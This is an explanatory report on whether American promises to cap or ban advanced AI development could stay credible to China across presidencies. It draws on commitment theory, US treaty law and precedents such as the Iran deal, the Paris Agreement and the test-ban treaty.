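# The credibility of American commitments to limit AI across administrations

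## What makes a promise between states believable

American commitments to limit AI are credible to the extent that other governments, above all China's, can rely on a promise by the United States to hold back the most advanced AI. Several proposals for avoiding a dangerous race between the two countries depend on such a promise. Some would cap the computing power used to build new systems, and others would rule out superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks. In either case, the promise has to outlast the president who makes it. Presidents serve four-year terms, and a successor may have campaigned against the agreement.

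Since the early Cold War, political scientists have studied what makes commitments between states believable, mostly with military threats and alliances in mind. The basic vocabulary comes from that work.

### Promises without a court

If a company breaks a contract, the other side can sue, and officials can seize the company's property to enforce the court's ruling. No comparable body can enforce a great power's promise. Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on credibility in foreign policy, points to the design of the United Nations, where the Secretary-General, the court and the General Assembly have little power of their own and the veto of the five permanent members often deadlocks the Security Council. The United States and China both hold that veto, so either could block any attempt by the Council to punish it for breaking an agreement on AI.

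*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, defines a commitment as a pledge to do or refrain from doing something in the future. A commitment is credible if adversaries believe the promiser will uphold it. Game theorists add a stricter test, that keeping the promise must still be the rational choice when the time comes to keep it, so sincerity at signing is not enough.

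A promise is believable if the promiser will be unable to break it, or will still have a reason to keep it when the time comes. Odysseus had himself lashed to the mast so that he could not break his word and steer towards the Sirens. The Greek cities that exchanged hostages during the Peloponnesian War, another of Reiter's examples, could still break the peace, but they knew that the enemy would then kill the hostages.

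### Sunk costs and tied hands

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a leader can back up a commitment: sinking costs, which means spending something now that no later choice will recover, and tying hands, which means making it damaging to break the commitment later.

Suppose a builder promises to finish a kitchen by June. She could pay for a detailed survey of the house before starting. That money is gone whether or not she finishes on time, so it reassures the customer only because a builder who did not care about the job would probably not have spent it. She could also sign a clause that cuts her fee for every week of delay, which would give her a financial reason to finish on time even if she stopped caring about the job.

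In arms control, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a hand-tying device. Any participant could notify the Security Council that another was seriously failing to perform. Unless the Council then passed a resolution within a set period to continue the relief from sanctions, UN sanctions returned automatically. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Iran could not rely on an ally in the Council to block the sanctions. Patell and Guest cite this "snapback" as a precedent for automatic punishments. It constrained Iran by penalizing Iranian cheating, but an American president who chose to leave the deal faced no matching penalty.

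In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war. The result that leaders never bluff depends on keeping the two kinds of signal separate. Moving troops to a border costs money whatever happens next and also improves the odds in a fight, and Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, showed that bluffing becomes possible again when a signal does both. Arms control measures often combine the two kinds. A state that scraps missiles before any agreement sinks the cost of the missiles and also ties its hands a little, because rebuilding takes time.

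Fearon was writing about threats. For promises of restraint, Patell and Guest find that sunk costs do very little to make a government believable. A government that secretly plans to exploit its advantage gains more from a rival's trust than an honest government does, so it will make any upfront sacrifice that the honest one would. Their model concerns a country on its way to overwhelming superiority, but the reasoning seems to apply to a cap on AI too, because a government that plans to break the cap later gains more than an honest one when its rival stops. The remaining option is for governments to tie their own hands. On Reiter's reading of the Cold War, states mostly avoid doing so because a binding commitment could drag them into the wrong war. A limit on AI differs from a threat to fight, but if governments are as reluctant to bind themselves as Reiter thinks, they are most likely to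 sign an agreement that lets them withdraw.

### Changes of government and changes of power

Most models of signalling assume that what a government wants, its "type", stays the same between the signal and the decision. Patell and Guest call the failure of this assumption the type shift problem. It can affect any government, since leaders die, lose power and change their minds. The risk is unusually visible when a government has fixed terms, because its rivals can look up the date on which its type may change. A costly signal from one administration is good evidence of what that administration wants, but weaker evidence of what the next one will want.

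A short calculation from their paper shows that a little doubt can be enough to undo a reassurance. One country promises restraint while on course to become far stronger, and its rival must either trust the promise or start a preventive war. Let *c* be the rival's loss from war, *L* its larger loss if it waits and the stronger country then turns on it, and *p* the chance that a restrained government becomes an aggressive one in the meantime. The expected loss from waiting is *p* × *L*, so the rival waits only if *p* ≤ *c*/*L*. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, the rival starts a war when that chance is above one in ten. The same inequality describes a rival deciding whether to stay inside an AI limit or resume the race.

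This calculation depends on the size of the penalty for breaking the promise. In the same paper's model of tied hands, even an aggressive government keeps the promise if the penalty is at least as large as what that government would gain by breaking it. It would then hardly matter who won the election. Type shift is dangerous when the penalty is smaller than that gain.

A penalty large enough at first to keep a state to its promise may become too small if the balance of power shifts. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several routes to war to one mechanism, a large and rapid change in relative strength. One of those routes is bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power, and Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967. Advanced AI would be another example if it brings anything like the military and economic advantages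 that many expect. Good faith does not help much. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the rising state would like to guarantee its future restraint and the declining state would like to accept, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state dominates.

Under an AI limit, *G* can therefore grow while *m* stays where the negotiators set it. If chips accumulate and training methods improve during the agreement, the gain from breaking out gets larger and takes less time to achieve. Patell and Guest add that a penalty that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer, and that such a country might care less about its reputation abroad. They also warn against assuming the worst, because rivals may doubt that AI can deliver that kind of dominance or that the United States is on track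 to get it, and the more they doubt it, the less reassurance they need.

### The case for democratic promises

A good deal of research suggests that democracies can make believable promises even though elections change their leaders. In *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, Gaubatz (1996) used the record of military alliances to test the old view that changeable voters make democracies unreliable, and found that alliances between democracies last longer.

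Lipson (2003) argues in *Reliable Partners* that democracies have a "contracting advantage" when they deal with each other. Constitutional rules, independent officials and the political damage from dropping a public commitment all restrain an elected leader. Open politics also makes deception hard, and when a democracy is thinking of breaking an agreement, its public debate gives the partner timely warning. Because China is not a democracy, only part of this argument applies to an agreement between Washington and Beijing. China could follow an American debate about leaving in the newspapers, but the United States would get far less warning if China were thinking of leaving.

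According to a review by Alm and Burkhart, the political scientist Lisa Martin argues in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that a formal role for the legislature makes a country's promises more credible, because legislatures nearly always help carry out international agreements at home. For example, American attempts to use food aid in ways that needed long-term commitments did not succeed without support in Congress. On this view, needing many people's agreement before the United States can make a promise also makes the promise hard to undo. Alm and Burkhart admired the book but noted that it rests on little original data and that its cases make it difficult to draw conclusions about accords as wide-ranging as the Kyoto climate agreement, which an AI limit would be.

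The most direct test of type shift is *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009), which examines whether bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001 ended early when a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous one. Such changes were associated with early exits in non-democracies but had no effect on the chance of an early exit in democracies.

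Alliances are imperfect evidence of reliability. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) argue in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* that states choose which friendly relationships to formalise in treaties, so a treaty's long life may reflect that choice more than reliability. Governments can also use a treaty deliberately to bind their successors. Mattes (2012), in *Democratic Reliability, Precommitment of Successor Governments, and the Choice of Alliance Commitment*, found that governments are more willing to sign a full defence pact when they expect to lose power soon to successors who may disagree with it. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to bind a future president, although the finding concerns help for an ally, and an AI limit would require restraint towards a rival.

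Later work went beyond alliances. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, argue that democratic rules reduce both a new leader's desire to change foreign policy and the opportunity to do so. Leaders need a large coalition to win an election, so a new leader's supporters tend to overlap with the previous leader's. Legislatures, courts and officials can also obstruct changes. In *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, an interview about the book, Mattes (2023) pointed out that Donald Trump railed against NATO throughout his first term but did not withdraw the United States from it.

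Trade was the exception, an area where democracies too changed policy when a leader with different supporters took office. Mattes noted that trade is highly salient, with clear winners and losers at home. A serious limit on AI would probably resemble trade more than an alliance in this respect, since it would cost some of the country's largest companies and their investors a great deal of money. Mattes also worried that polarisation could end the general pattern, particularly if undoing the other party's work becomes a goal in itself.

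### What a limit on AI would involve

Developers train an AI system by running huge amounts of data through computer chips, and governments can count the arithmetic operations this takes. A cap on training would forbid runs above a chosen number, which might have to fall over the years as better methods get more out of the same computation. Inspectors would have to establish that the known systems and data centres comply and that no secret ones exist. Patell and Guest, discussing checks on what AI systems can do, judge both tasks difficult because the tools are immature, developers want to protect their methods, and ruling out hidden data centres might mean tracking large amounts of computing hardware across the country. A ban on superintelligence would be harder to define than a cap, because it forbids a result, and somebody would have to judge in advance whether a planned system would reach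 it. All of these measures would fall mainly on private companies, so a president's own restraint would not be enough to deliver them.

The credibility of a promise also depends heavily on how long the limit is meant to last. A pause ends on a set date or when a condition is met, such as the arrival of better safety methods. A one-year pause that starts early in a presidency faces no presidential election, a ten-year pause spans at least two, and a permanent ban has to survive every future government while the gains from breaking it may keep growing. Patell and Guest observe that rivals may need restraint to hold only until the strategic situation changes, which makes the shorter promise useful as well as easier to believe. The weakness of a pause is that both sides know the race may resume, so each has a reason to spend the pause preparing.

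### Three questions about a pledge

People who ask whether the United States keeps its word often mean different things. They may be asking whether it will make a pledge, whether it will comply while the pledge is in force, or whether and when it will end the pledge. In the interview with Mattes, the interviewer names Trump's exit from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade deal, and Mattes names his exit from the Open Skies agreement on observation flights. Congress had never approved the trade deal, so the United States had not finished making that pledge. Open Skies was in force, and the United States left after giving the notice the treaty required. Neither case involved cheating, which for AI would mean something like secretly training a system above an agreed cap.

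Evidence on one question does not always apply to another. The alliance studies mostly count alliances that ended and provide little evidence about hidden violations. Involving a legislature makes a pledge harder to obtain and, if Martin is right, more likely to be carried out. Cheating is a rival's main concern in a one-year pause, but under a permanent ban, even an American government that never cheats could later withdraw.

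## The legal forms of an American pledge and how long each lasts

A president who wants to promise China a limit on AI can choose among several legal forms, which differ in whose consent the president needs and how hard it is for a successor to withdraw. The table lists them from hardest to easiest to obtain, which is also their usual ranking from strongest to weakest. It draws mainly on Mulligan (2023), *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for members of Congress.

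| Form | Who must agree | Binding in international law? | Changes domestic law without a further statute? | What a successor must do to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | Yes | Only where its terms are "self-executing" | Give notice under the treaty; presidents claim the power to do this alone |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and a majority in each house | Yes | Often, because Congress can change the law in the act that approves the agreement | Follow any exit route that Congress laid down; repealing the act takes a new one |
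| Sole executive agreement | The president | Yes | Sometimes, on matters within the president's own powers | End it alone |
| Political commitment | The president | No | No | Stop honouring it |
| Executive order | The president | No, because it addresses federal agencies and promises nothing to another state | It directs agencies, within powers the president already has | Sign another order |

### Forms that need Congress

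An Article II treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present and then ratification by the president, who must accept any conditions the senators attach. A congressional-executive agreement needs an ordinary act of Congress. Congress can pass that act after the negotiations, as it did for the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), or years beforehand, by authorising presidents to conclude agreements of a certain kind. Both forms are treaties under international law, so a foreign government gets the same legal promise either way.

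Presidents have put most arms control into Article II treaties, and senators have pressed them to do so. But a 1961 statute also allows agreements approved through legislation. It generally bars the executive from committing the country to militarily significant limits on its forces or armaments except by treaty or with further legislation from Congress. In May 1972 Richard Nixon signed one agreement of each kind on the same day. The treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles had no end date and went to the Senate. An interim agreement on offensive missiles went to both houses as a congressional-executive agreement and was meant to last five years while negotiators worked on something permanent.

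The interim agreement looks like the nearest precedent for a pause on AI. State Department officials choosing between the forms must weigh how long the agreement will last, along with past practice and the preference of Congress, so they could more readily justify the easier route for a short pause than for a permanent ban. Nobody has settled whether a cap on training runs would count as a limit on armaments, and the courts might refuse to decide. When opponents of NAFTA argued that it should have gone to the Senate as a treaty, a federal appeals court declined to rule on the issue because it was a political question.

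### What a ratified treaty changes at home

Ratifying a treaty does not necessarily bind private companies. American courts apply a treaty's terms directly only if they are self-executing, meaning that they take effect as law without further action by Congress. For other terms, Congress has to pass a separate law, which needs the approval of both houses rather than the Senate alone. Lower courts have held that a treaty cannot spend public money by itself, and have suggested that it cannot create crimes either. An AI limit would probably have to do both, to pay for inspectors and to punish companies that trained systems above the cap. If Congress never passed the separate law, the United States could be in breach of the treaty while its companies broke no American law.

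Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and Congress passed the statute applying it to people in the United States in 1998. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to apply that statute to a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on the mailbox of her husband's lover. The justices presumed that Congress had not meant to take over the prosecution of ordinary local crime from the states. They did not limit Congress's power to implement treaties, but the case suggests that a statute on AI should specify which companies and data centres it covers.

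It is also unclear whether Congress has a duty to pass such a law. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison disagreed in 1796 over whether the House had to fund a treaty that the Senate had approved, and no court has resolved the question.

### Why a later Congress can override a treaty

Even a treaty that Congress has fully implemented is only as secure in American courts as an ordinary law. The Constitution puts treaties and federal statutes on the same level, and when the two conflict, courts apply the newer one under the later-in-time rule, which the Supreme Court set out in *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888). If a future Congress passed a statute allowing American companies to exceed an agreed cap, American courts would follow the statute, and China could not get them to enforce the cap. The United States would still be obliged to China under international law to keep to the cap, and China could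 protest, retaliate or leave the agreement.

Congress cannot protect a statute from repeal by writing "Congress may not repeal this act" into it. The Constitution gives each Congress the same lawmaking power, so a majority in 2031 can repeal whatever a majority passed in 2027, including any clause forbidding repeal. Only a constitutional amendment could remove the subject from Congress's power.

Repealing a statute is still hard, because it takes both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto, and Senate minorities have often blocked bills by refusing to end debate. Statutes last mainly because of these obstacles. The Supreme Court wrote in 1884 that the enforcement of treaties depends on "the interest and the honor of the governments" that made them, which is close to what the political scientists concluded about promises that no court can enforce.

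### Promises that a president makes alone

A sole executive agreement binds the United States in international law on the president's authority alone. Nixon used one in 1973 to end American participation in the Vietnam War. The legal basis for such an agreement is strongest where the Constitution gives the president a power that Congress does not share, such as recognising foreign governments. On subjects that belong to Congress, such as commerce, lower courts have held that a conflicting statute prevails. Commerce includes the business of AI companies. A president would have a stronger legal basis for promising to restrain the government's own military systems, although the 1961 statute may be an obstacle to that too.

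A political commitment creates no legal obligation. In 1975, 35 states used this form for the Helsinki Accords, which covered borders, human rights and cooperation between the Cold War blocs. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) argues that such arrangements increasingly overshadow treaties and executive agreements. Recent presidents have used them for matters as different as Iran's nuclear programme and migration from Mexico, according to Brookings' *Use and abuse of non-binding international agreements*. A law that took effect in September 2023 requires the State Department to report significant nonbinding agreements to Congress every month, but it exempts those made under defence or intelligence authorities, so an AI pledge that the Pentagon negotiated might not have to be reported.

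Mulligan finds general agreement that presidents can end on their own any commitment they could make on their own. A president can also revoke an executive order alone. Such an order makes no promise to a foreign government, but a president can use it to carry one out. Joe Biden's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110, lasted until Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Agency regulations issued under a statute tend to last longer because the agency usually has to go through a public process to replace them.

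### Do treaties last longer?

Scholars disagree about whether the Senate's two-thirds vote makes a pledge last longer. Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, argued in 2008 that treaties are less reliable than congressional-executive agreements, which rest on a statute, because many treaties need a second law to take effect domestically and because a president can leave them more easily. Lisa Martin took the opposite view in a 2005 paper. Winning two-thirds of the Senate is hard, so in her model only a president who means to keep the promise will try. Yoo's *Rational Treaties* (2011) argues that a treaty is the stronger signal beforehand, but a congressional-executive agreement is the stronger guarantee afterwards.

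Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019) measured how long treaties and executive agreements lasted. It covered the 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012 and that appeared in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's official list. A companion guide records which agreements dropped off the list each year. Nyarko identified the treaties by their Senate document numbers, which executive agreements lack. Only 5% of the agreements were treaties. A fifth of all the agreements dropped off the list during the period, after 7.3 years on average.

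Most of the agreements were still in force when the data ended, so nobody could know their full lifespans. Nyarko therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study patients some of whom are still alive at the end of a trial. In simplified form, his main model is

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

where *h*(*t*) is the risk that an agreement of age *t* ends at that point, *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline risk at that age, *x* is 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement, and *β* measures the difference this makes. A negative *β* means that treaties end less often. Nyarko then added controls for the president who signed the agreement, its subject, the partner country, divided government and the president's support in the Senate. The result stayed negative and statistically significant in every version, and a second type of survival model agreed.

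The headline estimate is that an executive agreement made in 1982 had a 50% chance of breaking down by 2012, compared with 15% for a treaty. Both figures describe a "typical" agreement with the most common characteristics in the data, which is a defence agreement with Mexico under Ronald Reagan. The 50% is probably too high, because it seems to come from a curve of cumulative hazard, *H*, which adds up the risk over time. The probability that an agreement has ended is 1 − e^(−*H*). Values of 0.5 and 0.15 for *H* give probabilities of 39% and 14%, close to the 40% and 14% that Nyarko reads off his survival curves, so the gap between the two forms is still large.

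If the risk were the same every year, these figures would imply that about 1.7% of executive agreements and 0.5% of treaties end in a given year. The difference would hardly matter for a one-year pause. Over ten years, about 15% of executive agreements would end, compared with 5% of treaties, and the gap would keep growing under a permanent ban. All this assumes that an agreement's disappearance from the list is a fair measure of a broken or abandoned promise, which Nyarko's critics dispute.

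### Agreements that were meant to end

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko left out the most important variable, how long the parties intended the agreement to last. Between 1957 and 1967 the United States and Taiwan made four successive agreements on surplus American farm goods, each covering different products and quantities. Nyarko's method would count the end of each one as a death, although the cooperation continued for a decade. He also counts the 1991 START nuclear arms treaty as a death because it expired in December 2009. In Koremenos's sample of 76 agreements involving the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a planned end.

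Koremenos goes further and argues that an end date can make a promise more believable. Her best example is the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to secure their large shares, while African producers whose crops were growing fast wanted room to expand. It would have been almost impossible for them to agree on a permanent division. With a limited term, every country could do better by keeping the deal until it expired and then renegotiating. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% under the 1962 agreement to 30.8% under the 1983 one, and the countries continued to cooperate.

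AI is surely harder to predict than coffee, so by this argument a series of short limits might outlast a single permanent one. But coffee exporters still needed each other when each agreement expired. A country that had prepared during an AI limit, and expected to pull far ahead once it ended, might see no reason to sign the next one.

Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, criticizes *Treaties in Force* for not recording why an agreement dropped off the list. The United States may have withdrawn, its partner may have withdrawn, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a better one. Other agreements stay on the list long after everyone has started ignoring them. Nyarko argues in defence that an end date can itself reflect distrust, since a government that doubts its partner may insist on a short term. That is plausible for some agreements, but the data are still not a record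 of American withdrawals. The 1.7% and 0.5% are best read as upper estimates of how often the United States withdraws from ordinary agreements, and they are a poor guide to its conduct under a burdensome one.

### Does the treaty form cause durability?

Even if treaties last longer, they may only be a sign of promises that would have lasted anyway. A reliable sign might be enough for a rival deciding whether to trust the United States. But someone designing an AI agreement needs to know whether the treaty form itself helps promises last, because if it doesn't, pushing a weakly supported pledge through the Senate would not strengthen it.

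Nyarko tested whether the difficulty of winning a Senate vote deters less committed presidents from using treaties. If it does, treaties should outlast executive agreements by a wider margin when the president has little support in the Senate. The margin was only slightly wider. His estimate of *β* was −1.315 when support was low and −1.171 when it was higher, which puts a treaty's risk of ending at about 27% and 31% of an executive agreement's, respectively. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary. The president's party held between 45 and 55 seats for most of the agreements, so a two-thirds vote was usually hard to win and Nyarko had little variation in Senate support to study.

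Swaine looked at the examples scholars usually give of presidents using treaties to reassure foreign governments, and found that most of the requests for a treaty came from American senators. If reassurance were the purpose, one would expect the foreign governments to ask. Senators insisted on the treaty form for SALT II, the 1979 agreement on strategic arms, and again for the 2002 agreement with Russia to cut strategic warheads. In 2002 the Russians did reject an American proposal for parallel non-binding pledges and held out for a binding agreement, but they apparently cared less about which American procedure made it binding.

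Cohen (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko, “Giving the Treaty a Purpose”*, notes that congressional-executive agreements may last about as long as treaties if Congress approved them after the negotiations. This secondary result may matter more for AI than the main finding. The short-lived agreements are mostly those that presidents made under authority granted in advance. Only a handful were approved afterward, and Congress presumably saves such votes for agreements it takes seriously. Still, the data give little reason to insist on two-thirds of the Senate if majorities in both houses are willing to vote on the specific agreement.

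No legal form has guaranteed that a pledge will last. According to Cohen, by early 2019 the first Trump administration had left or announced that it would leave the Iran nuclear deal, the Paris climate agreement and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the Senate had approved. Cohen also suggests that presidents submit a pledge to the Senate when losing the vote would do little harm. The Obama administration submitted a disability rights convention, which it presented as a codification of existing American law, and failed to win approval. It did not submit the Iran and Paris agreements, where much more was at stake, to the two-thirds vote.

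### The Iran nuclear deal

The Iran deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was a political commitment. Iran concluded it on 14 July 2015 with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the other parties lifted sanctions.

On 9 March 2015, during the nuclear talks with Iran, 47 Republican senators published an open letter to Iran's leaders. They wrote that any deal Congress did not approve would be a mere executive agreement, which the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen". They added that Barack Obama's term would end in January 2017, while most of them would remain in office. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replied that a new administration would inherit its predecessor's obligations and that revoking the deal would violate international law. Both sides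 assumed the deal would have more legal force than it did. The State Department later confirmed that it was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, though the UN Security Council endorsed it in a resolution.

A law passed in May 2015 required the president to submit any nuclear deal with Iran to Congress, which could then consider disapproving it. Mulligan cites the law as an unusual case of Congress demanding to see even non-binding commitments. In September, 58 senators voted to proceed to a final vote on disapproval, two short of the 60 they needed. The deal survived with the support of 42 senators, while a treaty would have needed 67 if all 100 voted.

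The United States carried out its part of the Iran nuclear deal in a way that was easy to stop. Congress had never repealed its sanctions laws. Obama suspended them largely through waivers, which lapsed unless the sitting president renewed them every few months. Trump, who had campaigned against the deal, renewed the waivers for more than a year and then announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Trump fully restored the sanctions by November without a vote in Congress, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

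When the Biden administration tried to revive the deal, Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it again, and American officials said they could not give one. The talks failed. UN sanctions returned in September 2025 after Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback mechanism, and in October Iran declared that the deal's restrictions had ended.

The senators had correctly predicted the exit. But the United States suspended the sanctions for more than two years, including over a year under a president who despised the deal, and then withdrew openly. A one-year AI pause kept equally well would have lasted its full term. The record is very discouraging for a pledge meant to last decades.

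### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement on climate change is binding in international law, but negotiators wrote it so that an American president could join without Congress. Each country sets its own emissions target and has no legal duty to meet it. At the close of the conference in December 2015, the American delegation insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in a passage about rich countries' targets, because a binding target would probably have needed the Senate's consent. The Obama administration argued that it already had the legal authority to carry out the agreement, but opponents replied that the agreement was in substance a treaty.

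The United States formally accepted the Paris Agreement on 3 September 2016, and it came into force on 4 November, four days before voters elected Trump. He announced in June 2017 that the country would leave. But members could not give notice in their first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. The United States therefore left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country became a member again on 19 February 2021, after 107 days outside.

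Trump ordered a second exit from the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2025. The three-year wait had passed, so only the year's notice applied. The United States gave notice on 27 January 2025, left exactly a year later, and remains outside.

The waiting periods kept the United States formally in the Paris Agreement for almost all of Trump's first term, but they did little to preserve its climate policy. In his June 2017 speech, Trump said that the government would stop implementing the agreement that day, including the US emissions target. Because the target was not binding, missing it broke no legal obligation. The same waiting period would constrain a president more if it applied to a binding AI cap and inspectors could see whether American companies were complying.

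Because the president could act alone, the United States could rejoin the Paris Agreement in 2021 as easily as it had left. Being able to rejoin easily would be less useful in an AI agreement, because a system that an American company trained while the country was outside would still exist after it returned.

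## Winning two-thirds of the Senate

Obama did not submit the Iran deal or the Paris Agreement to the Senate as treaties because he had little hope of winning the vote. Senators would press a president who promised China a lasting limit on AI to submit it as a treaty. The vote is the hardest step, but a treaty can also fail long before the Senate votes.

### From signature to ratification

Signing a treaty does not yet commit the United States to carrying it out. After signing, the president decides whether and when to send the Senate the text and an article-by-article explanation from the State Department, a step called transmittal.

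The Senate refers treaties to its Foreign Relations Committee, whose chair decides whether to hold hearings and faces no deadline. Bills expire when a two-year Congress ends, but a treaty stays with the committee until the Senate acts on it or returns it to the president, and some have waited for decades.

If the committee approves the treaty, it sends the full Senate a resolution that grants consent and lists any conditions. A reservation changes what the United States undertakes to do, while an understanding records how the United States interprets an unclear passage. Other conditions place domestic requirements on the president, such as reporting to Congress. Senators can add conditions by a simple majority. A reservation exempting military systems from an AI treaty might win over some doubtful senators, but China could reject the change or demand the same exemption.

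The majority leader normally decides when the full Senate debates the treaty. Opponents can prolong the debate unless 60 senators vote to end it. Approving the treaty then requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. After the Senate consents, the president ratifies the treaty by signing a formal document and delivering it to the other side, but can still refuse to do so.

A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, that is 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs votes from both.

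### The defeat of the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is probably the closest thing to a permanent AI ban that the Senate has voted on. It forbids all nuclear explosions, including the tests that states use to develop better weapons, and it has no end date. Bill Clinton was the first leader to sign it, on 24 September 1996, and he sent it to the Senate a year later.

Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to consider the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty until Clinton submitted two unrelated agreements, one of them the Kyoto climate accord. The delay lasted almost two years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. The association supports the treaty, but its later analysis, *What Went Wrong*, also criticizes the White House for calling the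 treaty a top priority while putting its effort into other things, such as enlarging NATO.

In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators wrote to ask for hearings on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and in September one of them, Byron Dorgan, threatened to hold up the Senate's other business. The Democrats did not know that Jon Kyl, a Republican senator, and James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, had been quietly lobbying undecided Republicans. By 14 September, according to Kyl, 34 senators had agreed to vote against the treaty.

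At the end of that month Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, suddenly offered the Democrats the vote they had been demanding. They turned down his first proposal, which allowed ten hours of debate at six days' notice. On 1 October they accepted 18 hours of debate and a vote as early as 12 October, partly because they expected no vote until at least the middle of 2001 if they refused. The deal allowed each party's leaders only one amendment, so the administration had little room to add conditions that might win over doubters.

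Senate committees held three days of hearings on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, only one of them in the Foreign Relations Committee. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had 23 days in 1988. Trent Lott, the majority leader, replied to complaints about the schedule that among recent treaties, only the Chemical Weapons Convention had taken as much time on the Senate floor (Congressional Record, 1999). But floor time was a poor substitute for hearings. Richard Lugar, a Republican arms control specialist who voted against the test ban treaty, admitted that many senators knew little about it.

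Once Democrats realised they would lose, both parties' leaders looked for a way to postpone the vote. Lott wanted Clinton to ask for the delay and to promise not to bring the treaty back during his presidency. Clinton asked but would not make the promise. On 12 October the leaders tentatively agreed that the treaty would stay off the floor until 2001 except in "extraordinary circumstances". But changing the schedule required the consent of all 100 senators, and a few conservatives, including Helms and Kyl, refused.

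A simple majority could have put the treaty aside through a procedural vote, and 62 senators had signed a letter saying they preferred a delay. But Lott did not release his members to vote for one. The Senate voted 55 to 45 to go ahead, with every Republican in favour, including the four who later supported the treaty. Since there were only 45 Democrats, at least 17 of the senators who signed the letter must have voted against a delay.

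On 13 October the treaty received 48 votes, 19 short of the 67 it needed. Four Republicans and 44 Democrats voted yes. According to the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999), 51 senators voted no and Robert Byrd, a Democrat, answered "present".

A less rushed schedule might not have saved the treaty, because opponents had the votes to block it before the Democrats agreed to the debate. More hearings could still have changed some minds, as the lobbying already had.

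### What the senators disagreed about

Opponents argued that nobody could verify the treaty, because very small explosions might escape detection. Clinton conceded that such tests were hard to detect, but said the treaty would provide 321 monitoring stations around the world and allow inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Defence officials added that a test too small to detect would also be too small to matter militarily.

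Spring (2011), in *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, went further, arguing that the treaty never defines a nuclear explosion. The United States reads it as forbidding any nuclear yield, but other countries might read it more loosely. Senators would probably raise both complaints about a ban on superintelligence. The defence officials' answer would be weaker in that case, because as training methods improve, a run small enough to hide could still produce a dangerous system.

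A second dispute concerned the reliability of the American arsenal. Lott and others claimed that a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed tests after deployment to resolve problems. The Arms Control Association answered with a 1996 study by the three weapons laboratories. Of about 830 defects found between 1958 and 1993, tests had revealed less than 1%, and inspectors had found the rest by taking weapons apart. Of 387 tests since 1970, only one had detected a flaw caused by ageing. These figures are a good reply to the claim that tests find defects, but they don't address Lott's other claim, that tests were needed to check repairs.

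The directors of the three laboratories did not help the treaty's supporters when they testified that maintaining weapons without tests was "uncharted waters" and that success was not guaranteed. The next day they clarified that they were confident if Congress fully funded the work. The supporters have so far been right on this question, since the laboratories have certified the arsenal for decades without an explosive test.

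Schlesinger objected most strongly to the test ban treaty's unlimited duration. Supporters replied that the United States could always leave. Clinton had attached six safeguards to the treaty. Under one, the president would be prepared to withdraw under the supreme-interests clause if officials could no longer certify the safety or reliability of a critical nuclear weapon. Another kept the country ready to resume testing. Clinton's case to senators for a permanent ban therefore relied partly on assurances that the United States could leave it. An AI ban might need similar assurances to pass, but China would see them too, which could make it doubt that the United States would stay in.

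### A moratorium without a treaty

Hours after the treaty's defeat, Clinton announced that the United States would continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Congress had created it in 1992 as a nine-month pause. George W. Bush, then running for president, opposed the treaty but supported the moratorium. By October 2025 the country had gone 33 years without an explosive nuclear test, and the presidency had changed parties six times in that time.

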